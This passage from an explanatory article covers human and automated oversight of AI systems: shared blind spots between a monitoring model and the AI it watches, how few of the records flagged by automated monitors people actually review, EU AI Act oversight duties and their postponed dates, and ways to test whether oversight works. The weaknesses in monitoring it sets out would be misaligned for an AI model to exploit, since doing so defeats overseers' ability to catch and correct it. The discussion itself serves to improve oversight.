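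A warden may also share blind spots with the AI it watches. Bauer cites research on more than 350 language models. On one task, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using a warden from a different company may therefore help less than it seems to.

Wardens and bonuses for reviewers can't help with requests that no person sees. According to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Better incentives could improve the review of those 50, but the rest depend on the software that decides which records people see.

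### What European law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

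The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Companies must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which could help an employer find out whether past approvals were mistakes. Neither requirement covers how to pay or penalise reviewers.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most permission prompts from coding agents will probably fall outside both groups.

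Regulators will also have to decide how to tell whether oversight works. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist, with questions such as whether staff know that people tend to trust AI too much and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work for a set time and measure whether they notice faulty outputs and correctly overrule them. A checklist is cheaper, but a company could pass it with reviewers who approve everything. In a study of 40 clinicians that Bauer cites, 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance came from automation bias, so a qualified person won't necessarily catch the AI's mistakes.
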